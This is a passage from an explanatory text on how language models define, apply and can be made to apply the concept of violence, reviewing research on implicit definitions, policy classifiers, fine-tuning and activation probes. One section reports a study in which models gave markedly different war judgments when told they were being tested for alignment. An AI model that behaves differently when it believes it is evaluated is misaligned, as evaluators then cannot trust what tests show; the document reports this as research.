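Researchers in the label studies never asked the models to define violence, so they had to guess at each model's definition. A current model will readily give a fluent definition when asked, but that definition may predict the model's labels as poorly as people's definitions of terrorism predict which acts they call terrorism.

### Asking for a rule and working one out

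Suppose a model's stated definition of violence includes psychological harm, but the model labels the insult under the photograph "non-violence". Its implicit definition, the rule that best predicts its labels, is narrower than its stated definition. If the model moderates a website, the implicit definition determines which posts stay up.

An implicit definition is harder to identify because several rules can fit the same labels. In the radio study, for example, adding death threats changed some models' answers. A rule about threats would explain this, but so would a rule that flags any mention of killing. Testing more cases would rule out some rules, but more than one would always remain.

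Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether models can state a rule that their labels follow. The rules were simple enough that the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Each item was a string of five words or numbers, and a typical rule was that the string contains the word "lizard". The models saw examples with labels, then labelled new strings and stated the rule. On the rules that each model applied best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7 per cent of the time and GPT-4 72 per cent. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-3 until it labelled more than 90 per cent of strings correctly under ten rules, even when they altered the strings to mislead it. That version failed to state the rule in all 200 attempts.

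These models are old, and the improvement from one to the next suggests that current models would do better with lizards. For violence, though, there is no agreed set of correct answers to check the stated rule against.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, devised a method that needs no answer key. One model labels texts according to a prompt, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees only the texts and labels, and tries to write the prompt that produced them. The first model then labels new texts under both prompts, and the researchers measure how much information one set of labels gives about the other. They compare labels because the second model's prompt can sound like the original but fail on new texts.

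Among about 1,200 concepts, models easily conveyed to each other those that depend on a local pattern, such as the surprise ending. Others, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to stay hard to convey however capable the models became. These tended to involve identity and awareness of social groups. People showed moderate to high agreement on 76 per cent of the concepts that models struggled with, so people can share a concept that models find hard to put into words. Violence might be such a concept, since answers in the YouGov survey depended so much on who was acting, but this is a guess.

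### Correct definitions and wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a good definition is not safe evidence that a language model understands a concept, although teachers often accept it as evidence that a student does. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant string as valid or invalid, and they call the correct interpretation f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without having f*. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it answers the keystone questions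 correctly but its f differs from f* elsewhere.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could apply concepts they had defined correctly, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After giving a correct definition, the models misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the classification error rate so that guessing scores 1. They also failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to generate an example that met set constraints, and 40 per cent of the time when asked to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

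The claim that no human would fail in this way is the weakest part of the argument. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They offer examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but plenty of students memorise a definition for an exam and cannot use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a bias that includes holding models to standards that humans would not meet either. It also distinguishes competence from performance, since a model may have a capacity but fail to show it under a particular prompt. *PotARCin* (2026) mentions a similar problem with abstract puzzles, where models sometimes find a plausible rule but fail to carry it out.

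Newer models may also behave differently than the 2025 models did. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports that the GPT models it tested rarely had trouble applying a definition they were given, although that is a different task from following a definition they stated themselves.

A more basic obstacle for violence is that the framework assumes a single correct interpretation, and people who disagree about the insult disagree about what that interpretation is. Even for the psychological biases, the researchers needed experts to label 40 posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting", and other experts might have labeled them differently.

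A second test in the same paper avoids this obstacle by checking a model's judgments against items it wrote itself. The model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate query it judges whether the item is an example. The score is again twice the rate of contradictions, so that guessing scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

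### Agreement between generating and judging

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, turned the comparison into a suite of 12 tests. They ran the tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and collected 3,951 results covering 491 concepts. In each test, a model produces something meant to have a certain property, then judges whether it does. For example, one model listed "clearly marked" and "strategically important" as attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, then rejected its own list.

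The score corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa. On average, the models scored 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 when they judged their own invalid ones. Assuming a guess is right half the time, these scores mean that the models agreed with themselves on roughly 94 and 84 per cent of cases. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on invalid examples, well below chance.

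Some of this may reflect a tendency to answer yes, which Mancoridis and Hitzig say they have not fully separated from consistency. A model that calls everything violence, as two did in the radio study, would accept every example of violence it had written and fail only on its non-examples, so a version of the test for violence would need many non-examples.

A consistent model may also apply a concept badly. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency scores with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even when the analysis controlled for medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, greater consistency about a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. The finding needs repeating because the study covered only ten models and the association weakened considerably when the researchers left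 out one of the 12 tests.

That test checks whether a model will write an answer with incomplete reasons and then endorse it. Such a model may well give a patient sound advice but omit the warning to go to hospital if the pain gets worse. A model could also apply a purely physical definition of violence with perfect consistency and still disagree with most of the radio listeners about every insult.

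### The Counterexample Game

One way philosophers improve a definition is to look for counterexamples and revise the definition to handle them. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested language models on this procedure. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short seed definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model then described a concrete case that the definition would misclassify, another copy revised the definition to deal with the case, and the process repeated. The copy making the revisions was told not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

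In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The models saw the whole history of counterexamples and repairs in half of the chains, and only the current definition in the other half.

A counterexample is valid if the definition gets the case wrong. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus chains. On average they accepted 32 per cent as valid, while Opus, acting as a judge, accepted 60 per cent of them. The human was stricter in 96 of the 108 disagreements between a human and Opus.

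The humans didn't agree very well with each other either. Kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. Opus seems to have judged counterexamples by many of the same criteria as the humans, but less strictly.

A later Claude model, Opus 4.6, was lenient towards false definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would reject definitions that had been deliberately falsified. Most models rejected about 90 per cent or more, but Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on rejected only 63 per cent. It often noticed what was missing and accepted the definition anyway. This leniency and the earlier model's leniency towards objections could both come from a tendency to approve whatever the model is given, but results from two different models on two different tasks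 are weak evidence for that.

The seed definition of "game" was "A game is an activity done for fun", and the first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow. All five humans and Opus accepted this objection.

A later counterexample, children's make-believe with no fixed rules, is a problem for any definition of a game that requires rules. Opus accepted the counterexample on the grounds that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count make-believe as a game. Four of the five humans rejected it because they did not think make-believe without rules was a game. The fifth conceded that it plausibly was.

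Opus thinks the definition wrongly excludes make-believe and needs repair, while the four humans think the exclusion is correct and a repair would make the definition worse. The exercise can't settle this disagreement, because a counterexample tests a definition only if the participants already agree about the case. Opus's appeal to authorities doesn't help much, since psychologists may call make-believe a game for their own purposes.

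Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's accuracy ratings of the definitions rose slightly over the first two rounds, then levelled off. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48 to 9 per cent. People would probably have accepted fewer, since Opus accepted about twice as many as the humans did on the items both judged. Seeing the history of the chain made little difference.

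The falling share of good counterexamples is ambiguous, because they would also have become rarer if the definitions had been improving. The flat accuracy ratings suggest that the definitions were not improving, but these ratings come from the same lenient judge. The definitions themselves are better evidence. Drucker and Mahowald describe the longer ones as increasingly list-like, which the instructions told the models to avoid.

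### Models, method or concepts

The poor results are partly due to the models themselves. They produced many bad objections, and Opus found valid ones more often than the mixed group did, which suggests that model ability affects the results. All of these models came out before 2026, so newer ones may do better.

But the method would give anyone trouble, because the player who repairs the definition has to revise it even when the counterexample is invalid. A philosopher who heard the make-believe objection could say "that isn't a game" and leave the definition alone. When most of the objections are invalid, compulsory repairs will make a definition longer without making it better. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't ask people to play, so nobody knows how a 50-round human chain would turn out. They point out that philosophers do improve their analyses over long periods, though philosophers still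 have no agreed definition of knowledge.

The third possible reason definitions fail is that the concepts themselves lack necessary and sufficient conditions. A forum post titled *conceptual engineering* criticizes "counterexample philosophy" for assuming that concepts have them. If "game" is a family resemblance concept, as Wittgenstein thought, every definition of that kind will have counterexamples, and no patch will remove them all. The philosopher Bernard Suits disagreed and defended a definition of games.

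Some results fit the idea that concepts differ. In the Opus chains, 55 per cent of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" were valid, but only 12 per cent of those to "mistake", and the differences were fairly stable from chain to chain. Giving up resentment stayed in almost every definition of forgiving, while the condition that an expert must understand principles, not just have knowledge, came and went about four times per chain. A prototype would explain this if understanding principles makes someone a more typical expert without being necessary, because one case would then remove the condition and another would restore it. The same pattern could also occur if the model simply lost track of its reasons.

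A control would help show whether the concept, the models or the method caused the difficulty. Researchers could run the same procedure on a concept known to have a definition, such as "prime number", starting from a faulty definition. If the repairs produced the right definition and the models then failed to find valid counterexamples, the difficulty with "game" would be due more to the concept. If the definition still grew to 95 words, the models or the method would be the cause. Until someone tries this, the experiment gives little reason to abandon necessary and sufficient conditions, but it does give reason to doubt that 50 rounds of repair will find them.

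Violence is not among the 14 concepts that Drucker and Mahowald name in their text, so applying their results to violence is an inference. The inference is reasonable because their concepts include consenting, cheating and forgiving, which, like violence, mix description with moral judgment.

### A short chain for violence

The chain below is the author's illustration. No model produced it. The seed definition is "physical force that injures a person".

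| Round | Counterexample | Repaired definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A paramedic breaks a man's rib while restarting his heart. | Injuring a person on purpose by physical force |
| 2 | A man shoots at his neighbour and misses. | Physical force used with the aim of injuring a person |
| 3 | A woman writes under a former colleague's photograph that he is worthless, meaning to hurt him. | Physical force or words used with the aim of injuring a person or seriously distressing them |
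| 4 | A restaurant critic writes a savage but honest review, hoping to upset a chef she dislikes. | The same, unless the words express an honest opinion |
| 5 | The woman sincerely believes that her former colleague is worthless. | ? |

The first two rounds go well because nearly everyone agrees that the gunman was violent and the paramedic wasn't, and each repair fixes a real fault by adding only a few words.

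The make-believe problem returns in round 3. Most of the radio listeners would accept the insult as a counterexample and want the definition changed. Coady would reject it and keep the definition from round 2, though he would soon have to address the case of poisoners. The game cannot settle who is right, because they wanted to use the definition to decide whether the insult is violence.

If the players side with the listeners, the new definition covers the critic, whom few people would call violent, so they add an exception for honest opinions. That exception also excludes the woman's insult if she means what she wrote, and the insult was the only reason for mentioning words. The players can drop the exception, so that the definition covers the critic again, or add another clause that distinguishes the critic from the woman. They might say that the critic was judging the food and the woman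 was judging the man, but then someone will think of a critic who says that the chef himself is worthless.

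## Experiments that change the definition or the prompt

A designer can stop debating counterexamples by choosing one definition and writing it into the prompt. Suppose the definition counts public insults as violence, but the model labelled them "non-violence" before the definition was added. If the stipulated definition overrides the model's implicit one, the model should now label public insults "violence", and its labels for beatings should stay the same.

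### Twenty definitions of hate speech

Hate speech is a useful comparison because the term, like "violence", both describes and condemns. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collects 20 definitions of it from research papers, social media rules, official documents and two chatbots, and breaks them down into 14 elements. Four are basic: a form of communication, problematic content, a target, and an attack on characteristics attributed to the target's group. A definition without the fourth covers any offensive remark. The other ten give more detail about the basic elements or add something, such as the consequences of hate speech, an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions, or a note that hate can be implicit.

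The team recombined most of the elements into new definitions, wording each element the same way every time. Three small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XL) then labelled 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. HateCheck contains artificial test cases, Learning from the Worst is a curated collection of difficult texts, and Measuring Hate Speech contains real social media posts.

The researchers scored the labels by macro-F1. For one label, F1 combines precision P (the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct) with recall R (the share of the texts that should get the label and do):

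F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "hate speech" and "not hate speech". About 68 per cent of the texts were hate speech, so a program that always gave that label would score only about 41 out of 100. Each cell below gives three scores, one with no definition, one with the dataset's own definition, and one with the best of the 18 definitions tried.

| | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech |
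|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 84.8 / 76.7 / 80.1 | 72.1 / 73.9 / 74.2 | 75.9 / 74.2 / 74.7 |
| Mistral | 78.6 / 75.1 / 81.7 | 56.1 / 53.8 / 62.2 | 79.1 / 77.1 / 78.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 72.2 / 76.0 / 76.3 | 61.0 / 62.4 / 64.2 | 74.2 / 74.8 / 75.5 |

The third figure in each cell is biased upward because it is the highest of 18 scores. Even so, in three of the nine cells, every definition scored lower than using no definition. Adding a dataset's own definition lowered the score in five cells, even though that definition should fit the dataset's labels best.

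The effect differed by model partly because the models started with different errors. Llama tended to label harmless texts as hate speech, and a definition made it do so more often, though it also missed less hate speech. Mistral tended to miss hate speech, but definitions mostly reduced its false alarms. It did better when the definition mentioned implicit hate. Flan-T5 improved with every definition. Melis and colleagues also suspect that Llama had seen HateCheck during training, which would explain why it did so well on HateCheck without a definition.

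Adding a single element to the definition could shift the boundary in a predictable direction. When the definition included the exception for attacks on personality or opinions, Mistral's error rate on misleading but harmless texts fell from 35 to 23 per cent, but its error rate on hate speech disguised by altered spelling rose from 21 to 29 per cent. Wording also affected the scores. The definition that comes with Measuring Hate Speech has the same elements as the team's basic definition, but Llama scored 74.2 with one and 70.7 with the other.

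Llama also mislabelled 94 per cent of the HateCheck texts that counter hate speech, such as a sentence calling anyone who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. Similarly, most models in the radio study labelled the TV host's interruption as violence, perhaps because the sentence mentioned killing.

These scores measure agreement with the datasets' labels, not how well a model follows the definition. A model that applied the exception perfectly would lose points wherever the annotators had ignored it. Testing whether a stipulated definition overrides an implicit one requires cases where the two lead to different labels.

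### Definitions that contradict the usual meaning

Fonseca and Cohen (2023) swapped the definitions of categories in *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*. Models sorted sentences from chemistry papers into categories such as "background", "results" and "conclusion", and sentences from company reports into types of capital. In one condition, every category had another category's definition, so "background" might come with the definition of "conclusion". The researchers marked the answers against the original categories, so a model that followed the swapped definitions should have scored worse.

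Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored about the same with the original and swapped definitions, so they were probably relying on the familiar labels. Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored worse with the swapped definitions, as models that follow the definitions should. Falcon 180B behaved like the small models, so size alone was not enough to make a model follow the definitions.

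When given a definition, the larger models could also use a nonsense label, such as "Snizzlewump", about as well as the real one. But GPT-3.5 rarely complied when the definition of "results" appeared under the label "conclusion". Fonseca and Cohen suggest that similarity between concepts may affect how well models follow swapped definitions. If so, a definition of violence that differs only slightly from ordinary usage could be harder to impose than a very different one.

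Some newer models follow explicit redefinitions almost every time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* tested models on 1,244 human-written questions that give a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 per cent of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95 per cent. When the researchers removed the redefinition, both models used the ordinary meaning about 98 per cent of the time, so the definition caused the change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63 per cent, so a designer can't assume that every recent model will follow a redefinition.

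Definitions in real documents are harder to apply. In one of the study's contracts, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, so a distributor need not report misuse of a similar name that isn't listed. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the contracts' definitions corrected 163 of its 320 wrong answers but made 83 right answers wrong. Some definitions referred to parts of the contract that the model did not have. Some questions were also faulty. Models had drafted the answer key, and one author checked 27 questions from across the datasets, many chosen because other models had disagreed about them. The sources supported the keyed answer for only ten.

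The same study tested whether a model can supply the missing definition itself. On questions about invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70 per cent correctly with no definition, 97 per cent with the source's definition and 71 per cent with its own explanation. Compared with no definition, its own explanation made 86 wrong answers right and 79 right answers wrong. Asking a model to define violence before labelling may therefore change many labels without bringing them closer to the designer's definition.

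Models use a supplied definition less often when it is worded tentatively. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave models unusual meanings for words in translation tasks. The models often used these meanings even when told to ignore them. Changing "means" to "may mean" reduced the share of answers that used the supplied meaning from 75 to 57 per cent.

Text that comes after the definition can also undo it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a redefinition strongly changed which word a model predicted next, but a later sentence that contradicted the redefinition, or used the conventional name for the thing, reversed the change. A moderation prompt usually puts the policy before the post. A post containing the claim "words can't be violence" might therefore weaken the effect of a policy that counts some words as violence, although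 the study did not test any moral terms.

"Trademarks" and "results" carry little moral weight, so success with such words doesn't guarantee success with "violence". Developers train models to respond cautiously to violent content, and that training may make it harder for models to apply a definition that excludes some of that content.

### Counting threats in films

Changing a definition can change a count severalfold. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, a model marked 715 of the 10,634 lines of speech in the test clips as threats, or about 6.7 per cent. When the definition no longer included giving orders, the number fell to 129 on the same clips, or about 1.2 per cent.

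The two prompts differ in how they treat insults as well as orders. The first covered a speaker who "gives orders at weapon point, or verbally attacks someone". The second required a threat to hurt or kill, or a demand backed by such a threat, and excluded ordinary orders, arguments, insults and rude remarks. The insult under the photograph is a verbal attack, so it could count as a threat under the first definition but not under the second.

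The first definition does not account for all 715 lines either. Many were ordinary film commands, and the prompt mentioned only orders given at weapon point. The model seems to have applied the definition too broadly, and the second prompt both narrowed the category and prevented that mistake. Without separate human labels for these lines, we can't tell how much of the drop came from each effect, or whether 129 is close to the number that people would mark.

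A reported count of 715 or 129 threats in films therefore means little without the prompt. If a website announced that violent posts had fallen by 80 per cent in a year, readers would need to know whether it had also rewritten its policy or replaced its model. Comparisons between countries or websites have the same problem even if every count is accurate under its own definition.

Another prompt in the study asked a model to describe the video and to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw them. But the model ended 91 per cent of its descriptions by listing what was not visible, sometimes just after describing a gun. Merely naming a category in a prompt can therefore put it in the output, where a later step may wrongly count it as evidence.

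### One sentence about alignment

A prompt can change a model's judgments without mentioning a definition. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a national leader deciding whether to start a war. The prompt described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each as low or high, which gave 32 scenarios. For each scenario, each model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100, ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added to the prompt and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

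The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the largest drop, from 26.8 to almost zero.

Adding the sentence also changed which features mattered most. This was a conjoint experiment, like the terrorism surveys, so Chupilkin could estimate the effect of each feature separately. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 of them with it. The ratings were also closer together with the sentence, so the table gives each effect in standard deviations, which adjusts for the spread of the ratings. The table doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered willingness.

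| Feature changed from low to high | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Civilian victims became the most influential feature mainly because the other features lost influence. The small rise in their own effect could be chance. Military deaths counted for less than before, but an evaluator who saw only the lower averages might miss this and conclude that the sentence had made the models more concerned about human suffering.

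Chupilkin found that changing the prompt can make a model less likely to label cases "violence" and can also change how much intent or injury affects the label. If only the first change occurred, the cases might keep their order from most to least violent, and researchers could treat the change as a higher threshold. The second change alters the rule that best predicts the labels. An implicit definition of violence inferred from labels collected with one prompt may therefore not predict the model's labels under another.

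Applying this result to violence labels is an inference, because Chupilkin asked how willing the models were to start a war. A model could call all 32 wars violence regardless of what it would do as leader. People may also answer differently when they know that someone is assessing their values, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they have no stable concept of war. The experiment didn't test an irrelevant extra sentence, so it can't separate the effect of mentioning alignment from the effect of adding any sentence, though it would be surprising if an irrelevant one lowered the ratings of all 20 models.

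Researchers could test this directly with little effort. They could collect labels for the insult, the roadblock, the poisoning and a few dozen other cases, with and without the sentence, and check whether the cases stay in the same order.

### A policy read at run time

An organisation that wants its own boundary can write a policy for the model to read with each case, fine-tune the model on labelled cases, or correct the model's answers afterwards. (Steering, which changes a model's internal activations, is a further option.)

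*LPG* (2026) describes two older moderation models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, as classifiers trained on fixed lists of harms, and says they cannot adapt to a customer's rules. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning models with 20 and 120 billion parameters that classify content according to a policy supplied with that content. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists gpt-oss-safeguard alongside SingGuard, a policy-adaptive model that handles more than text. A website using such a model can start counting public insults as violence by editing its policy.

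*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models apply policies they have just read. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies. The first policy contains about 16 rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third recasts the rules in a fictional framework with invented concepts. The model has to list every rule the conversation violates, and an answer counts as an exact match only if the whole list is right.

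| Exact matches | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The models are better at applying a single rule than these figures suggest. If GPT-5.5's errors on different rules were independent, it would need to judge about 96 per cent of rules correctly to get every rule right in 54 per cent of lists of 16. The same calculation gives about 96 per cent for the second kind of policy, which has roughly 29 rules, and 94 per cent for the third, which has roughly 33. Much of the drop between columns could therefore come from longer lists. Most rules aren't violated in a given conversation, though, so a model could get many of them right by always answering "not violated".

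The fictional policies are the closest to a stipulated definition that departs from ordinary usage, because a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm to apply them. gpt-oss-safeguard scored lower on these policies even when it judged one rule at a time. Zhang and colleagues also found that models matched keywords without checking who was speaking or whether the chatbot endorsed the claim. GPT-5.5 sometimes took a view to be the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. A policy on violence would need to prevent the same mistake with the TV host.

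*LPG* suggests testing whether a classifier uses its policy by changing the rules so that the correct verdict flips. A model that relies on the policy should change its answer, while one that relies on its prior judgment of the content will keep marking it unsafe. For violence, a tester could have the classifier label the same boxing match under a policy that excludes consensual fights from violence and again under one that includes them.

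### Fine-tuning on labelled cases

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on cases that people have labelled, which changes the model's parameters. It doesn't require a written definition, which helps if the labellers agree about cases but can't explain why. However, changing the concept's boundary later requires new labels and more training.

In Sherburn and colleagues' word-string experiment, a fine-tuned GPT-3 learned its rules well but couldn't state them. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a boundary that nobody can inspect by asking the model. The model's success is also weak evidence of how a model would handle unlisted cases, because each boundary followed one exact rule and the new strings were much like the training strings.

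A set of labels for violence usually fits more than one rule. Suppose a designer fine-tunes a model on the radio listeners' majority labels, with beatings, groping and insults marked "violence" and the roadblock marked "non-violence". The labels may fit both a rule about harming a particular person and a rule about conduct that the listeners condemn. These rules give different answers for a crowd that cheers a politician's death, since the crowd may disgust people without harming anyone further. The training cases don't determine which answer the fine-tuned model will give. A designer could add the crowd to the training set, but would have to anticipate that case first.

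Evidence about fine-tuning on a contested moral concept is limited. A good experiment would train several copies of a model on the same labels, leaving out entire categories of cases (all the property damage, for example), and measure whether the copies agree with people and with one another on the omitted cases.

### Correcting answers afterwards

Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, leave the model unchanged and translate its labels. They take up to 100 cases that both people and the model have labelled, and fit a table of weights W:

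W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY

Each row of Z records the model's label for one case, with a 1 in the column for that label and 0 elsewhere. Each row of Y records the human label in the same way. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a tiny number that keeps the calculation stable. Since the model gives each case exactly one label, the formula reduces to simple counting:

W(a, b) = n(a, b) / (n(a) + λ)

Here n(a) is the number of cases that the model labelled a, and n(a, b) is the number of those that people labelled b. The correction replaces each model label with the label that people most often gave the same cases. For example, if a model labelled 40 cases "non-violence" and people labelled 30 of them "violence", the correction changes all of the model's later "non-violence" labels to "violence".

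Translating labels works well when a model uses a label consistently but differently from people. In one task, a nurse often marked questions "not medical" where models chose "non-serious". Translating the label raised agreement from 6–11 per cent to 68–80 per cent, depending on the model. Putting one example of each label in the prompt barely helped on average across the tasks.

Van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement of 142 per cent across 29 tasks and three models, but a few extreme cases inflate this figure. For Llama 3 70B, agreement on one task rose from 2.6 to 80.2 per cent, an improvement of about 3,000 per cent. That task and the nurse's together account for nearly nine-tenths of the model's average gain. A fairer summary is that the correction improved agreement on 72 to 83 per cent of tasks, depending on the model.

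The team also fitted a correction to coherence ratings in one dataset and applied it to three others. The corrected ratings were better than the uncorrected ones in every case. For Llama and Claude, the correction worked as well or nearly as well as one fitted to each dataset, but for Mixtral it did 9 to 11 percentage points worse. The test used new data but kept the same question and rating scale.

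For violence, the method has a more basic limit, because the correction depends only on the model's label and not on the case. It could not have helped the two models in the radio study that called every sentence violence, since any correction would still give all 22 sentences the same label. Of the ten models that used the labels more selectively, seven answered "non-violence" to the public insult and five to the roadblock, so at least two gave that answer to both. Most listeners called the insult violence and the roadblock non-violence. Correcting these models' label for the insult would therefore also change their label for the roadblock, which already matched the majority.

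A correction that used the model's probabilities could do better if the model gave "violence" a higher probability for the insult than for the roadblock. The designer could then set a threshold between the two probabilities, as Purushothama and colleagues did with GPT-4's probabilities in the insurance disputes. But a threshold can't change the order of the cases, so it fails when the model gives the roadblock the higher probability.

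Of these methods, a written policy seems most likely to cover cases that nobody listed, if the model is strong enough to apply it. For example, a man might fly a drone outside his former wife's bedroom window every night to frighten her. A policy that counts repeated acts meant to terrify someone as violence covers this case, even if its writer never thought of drones, and a moderator can check the verdict against the text. A fine-tuned model may also label the case as the designer would want, but the designer has to test it to find out. If the model's original answer is "non-violence", an output correction will treat the case exactly like every other case with that label.

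## Evidence from inside the models

Adding a policy to a model's input or correcting its output does not explain why the model labelled the public insult "non-violence". The model may not have detected the humiliation, or it may have detected it but given it no weight. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes a text. This requires access to the model's parameters, so most of the work uses open-weight models.

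### Fitting a probe and steering

To look for a concept in the activations, a researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in that concept and, ideally, in nothing else. The researcher runs the model on every text and records the activations at one layer, which may be 2,048 numbers per text in a small model. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

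p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant that sets the position of the boundary. The weights also define the direction in which the probability of "violence" rises fastest. A simple way to find w is to subtract the average activation of the non-violent texts from that of the violent ones. The researcher can then choose b so that the boundary lies halfway between the two averages.

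In the invented example below, each activation has only two numbers. The first increases with the physical force described in the text, and the second with the humiliation. Two labellers use different conceptions of violence, one narrow and one broad.

| Text | Activation | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing | (5, 1) | Violence | Violence |
| Beating | (5, 3) | Violence | Violence |
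| Public insult | (1, 4) | Not violence | Violence |
| Picnic | (1, 0) | Not violence | Not violence |

With the narrow labels, the average activations are (5, 2) for violence and (1, 2) for the rest, so w is (4, 0) and b is −12. The researcher then tests the probe on texts not used to fit it. A shove with activation (3.5, 1) gives 4 × 3.5 − 12 = 2, or a probability of 0.88. This test is essential because a probe with 2,048 weights can separate a few dozen training texts under almost any labeling.

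Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αw

With α = 0.6, the insult's activation moves from (1, 4) to (3.4, 4), past the probe's boundary at 3. This shift guarantees that the probe will classify it as violence, so the classification isn't evidence of anything. The researcher has to check whether the model's own answer changes.

A probe finds only what the researcher looks for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns from the activations without being given a concept to find. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + b, where dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is how strongly it is active. A penalty during training keeps most of the fᵢ at or near zero for any one text, which encourages each direction, or feature, to specialise. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features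 in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to small models such as Pythia-70M. *Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Researchers usually name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most. They might call one "violence" because its strongest texts describe stabbings, but a name based on typical cases gives them little information about which borderline cases the feature covers.

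### Information, use and definition

A probe that labels new texts correctly is evidence that the model's activations contain the information needed to assign those labels. The activations also contain much other information, such as whether a scene takes place indoors, and the model may not use most of it when classifying violence.

Steering provides evidence that a model uses a concept, because it changes the activations without changing the text. But a big enough push in almost any direction can disturb a model's answers. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steers models towards pleasant or unpleasant states such as serenity and dread. To control for the size of the push, it scales its comparison directions to change the activations by the same amount as the direction under study. If the comparison directions change the answers just as much, the result isn't evidence that the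 model uses the concept.

Even a direction that passes this control may not be the model's definition. Suppose the model in the example answers "violence" whenever the first number, force, exceeds 3, regardless of humiliation. With the broad labels, w is about (2.67, 2.67), and the probe classifies all four texts as the broad labeller did. Steering the insult along this diagonal with α = 0.8 moves it to about (3.13, 6.13), which changes the model's answer to "violence". The probe and the steering both succeed with a direction that includes humiliation, but the steering works only because the direction also points partly towards force.

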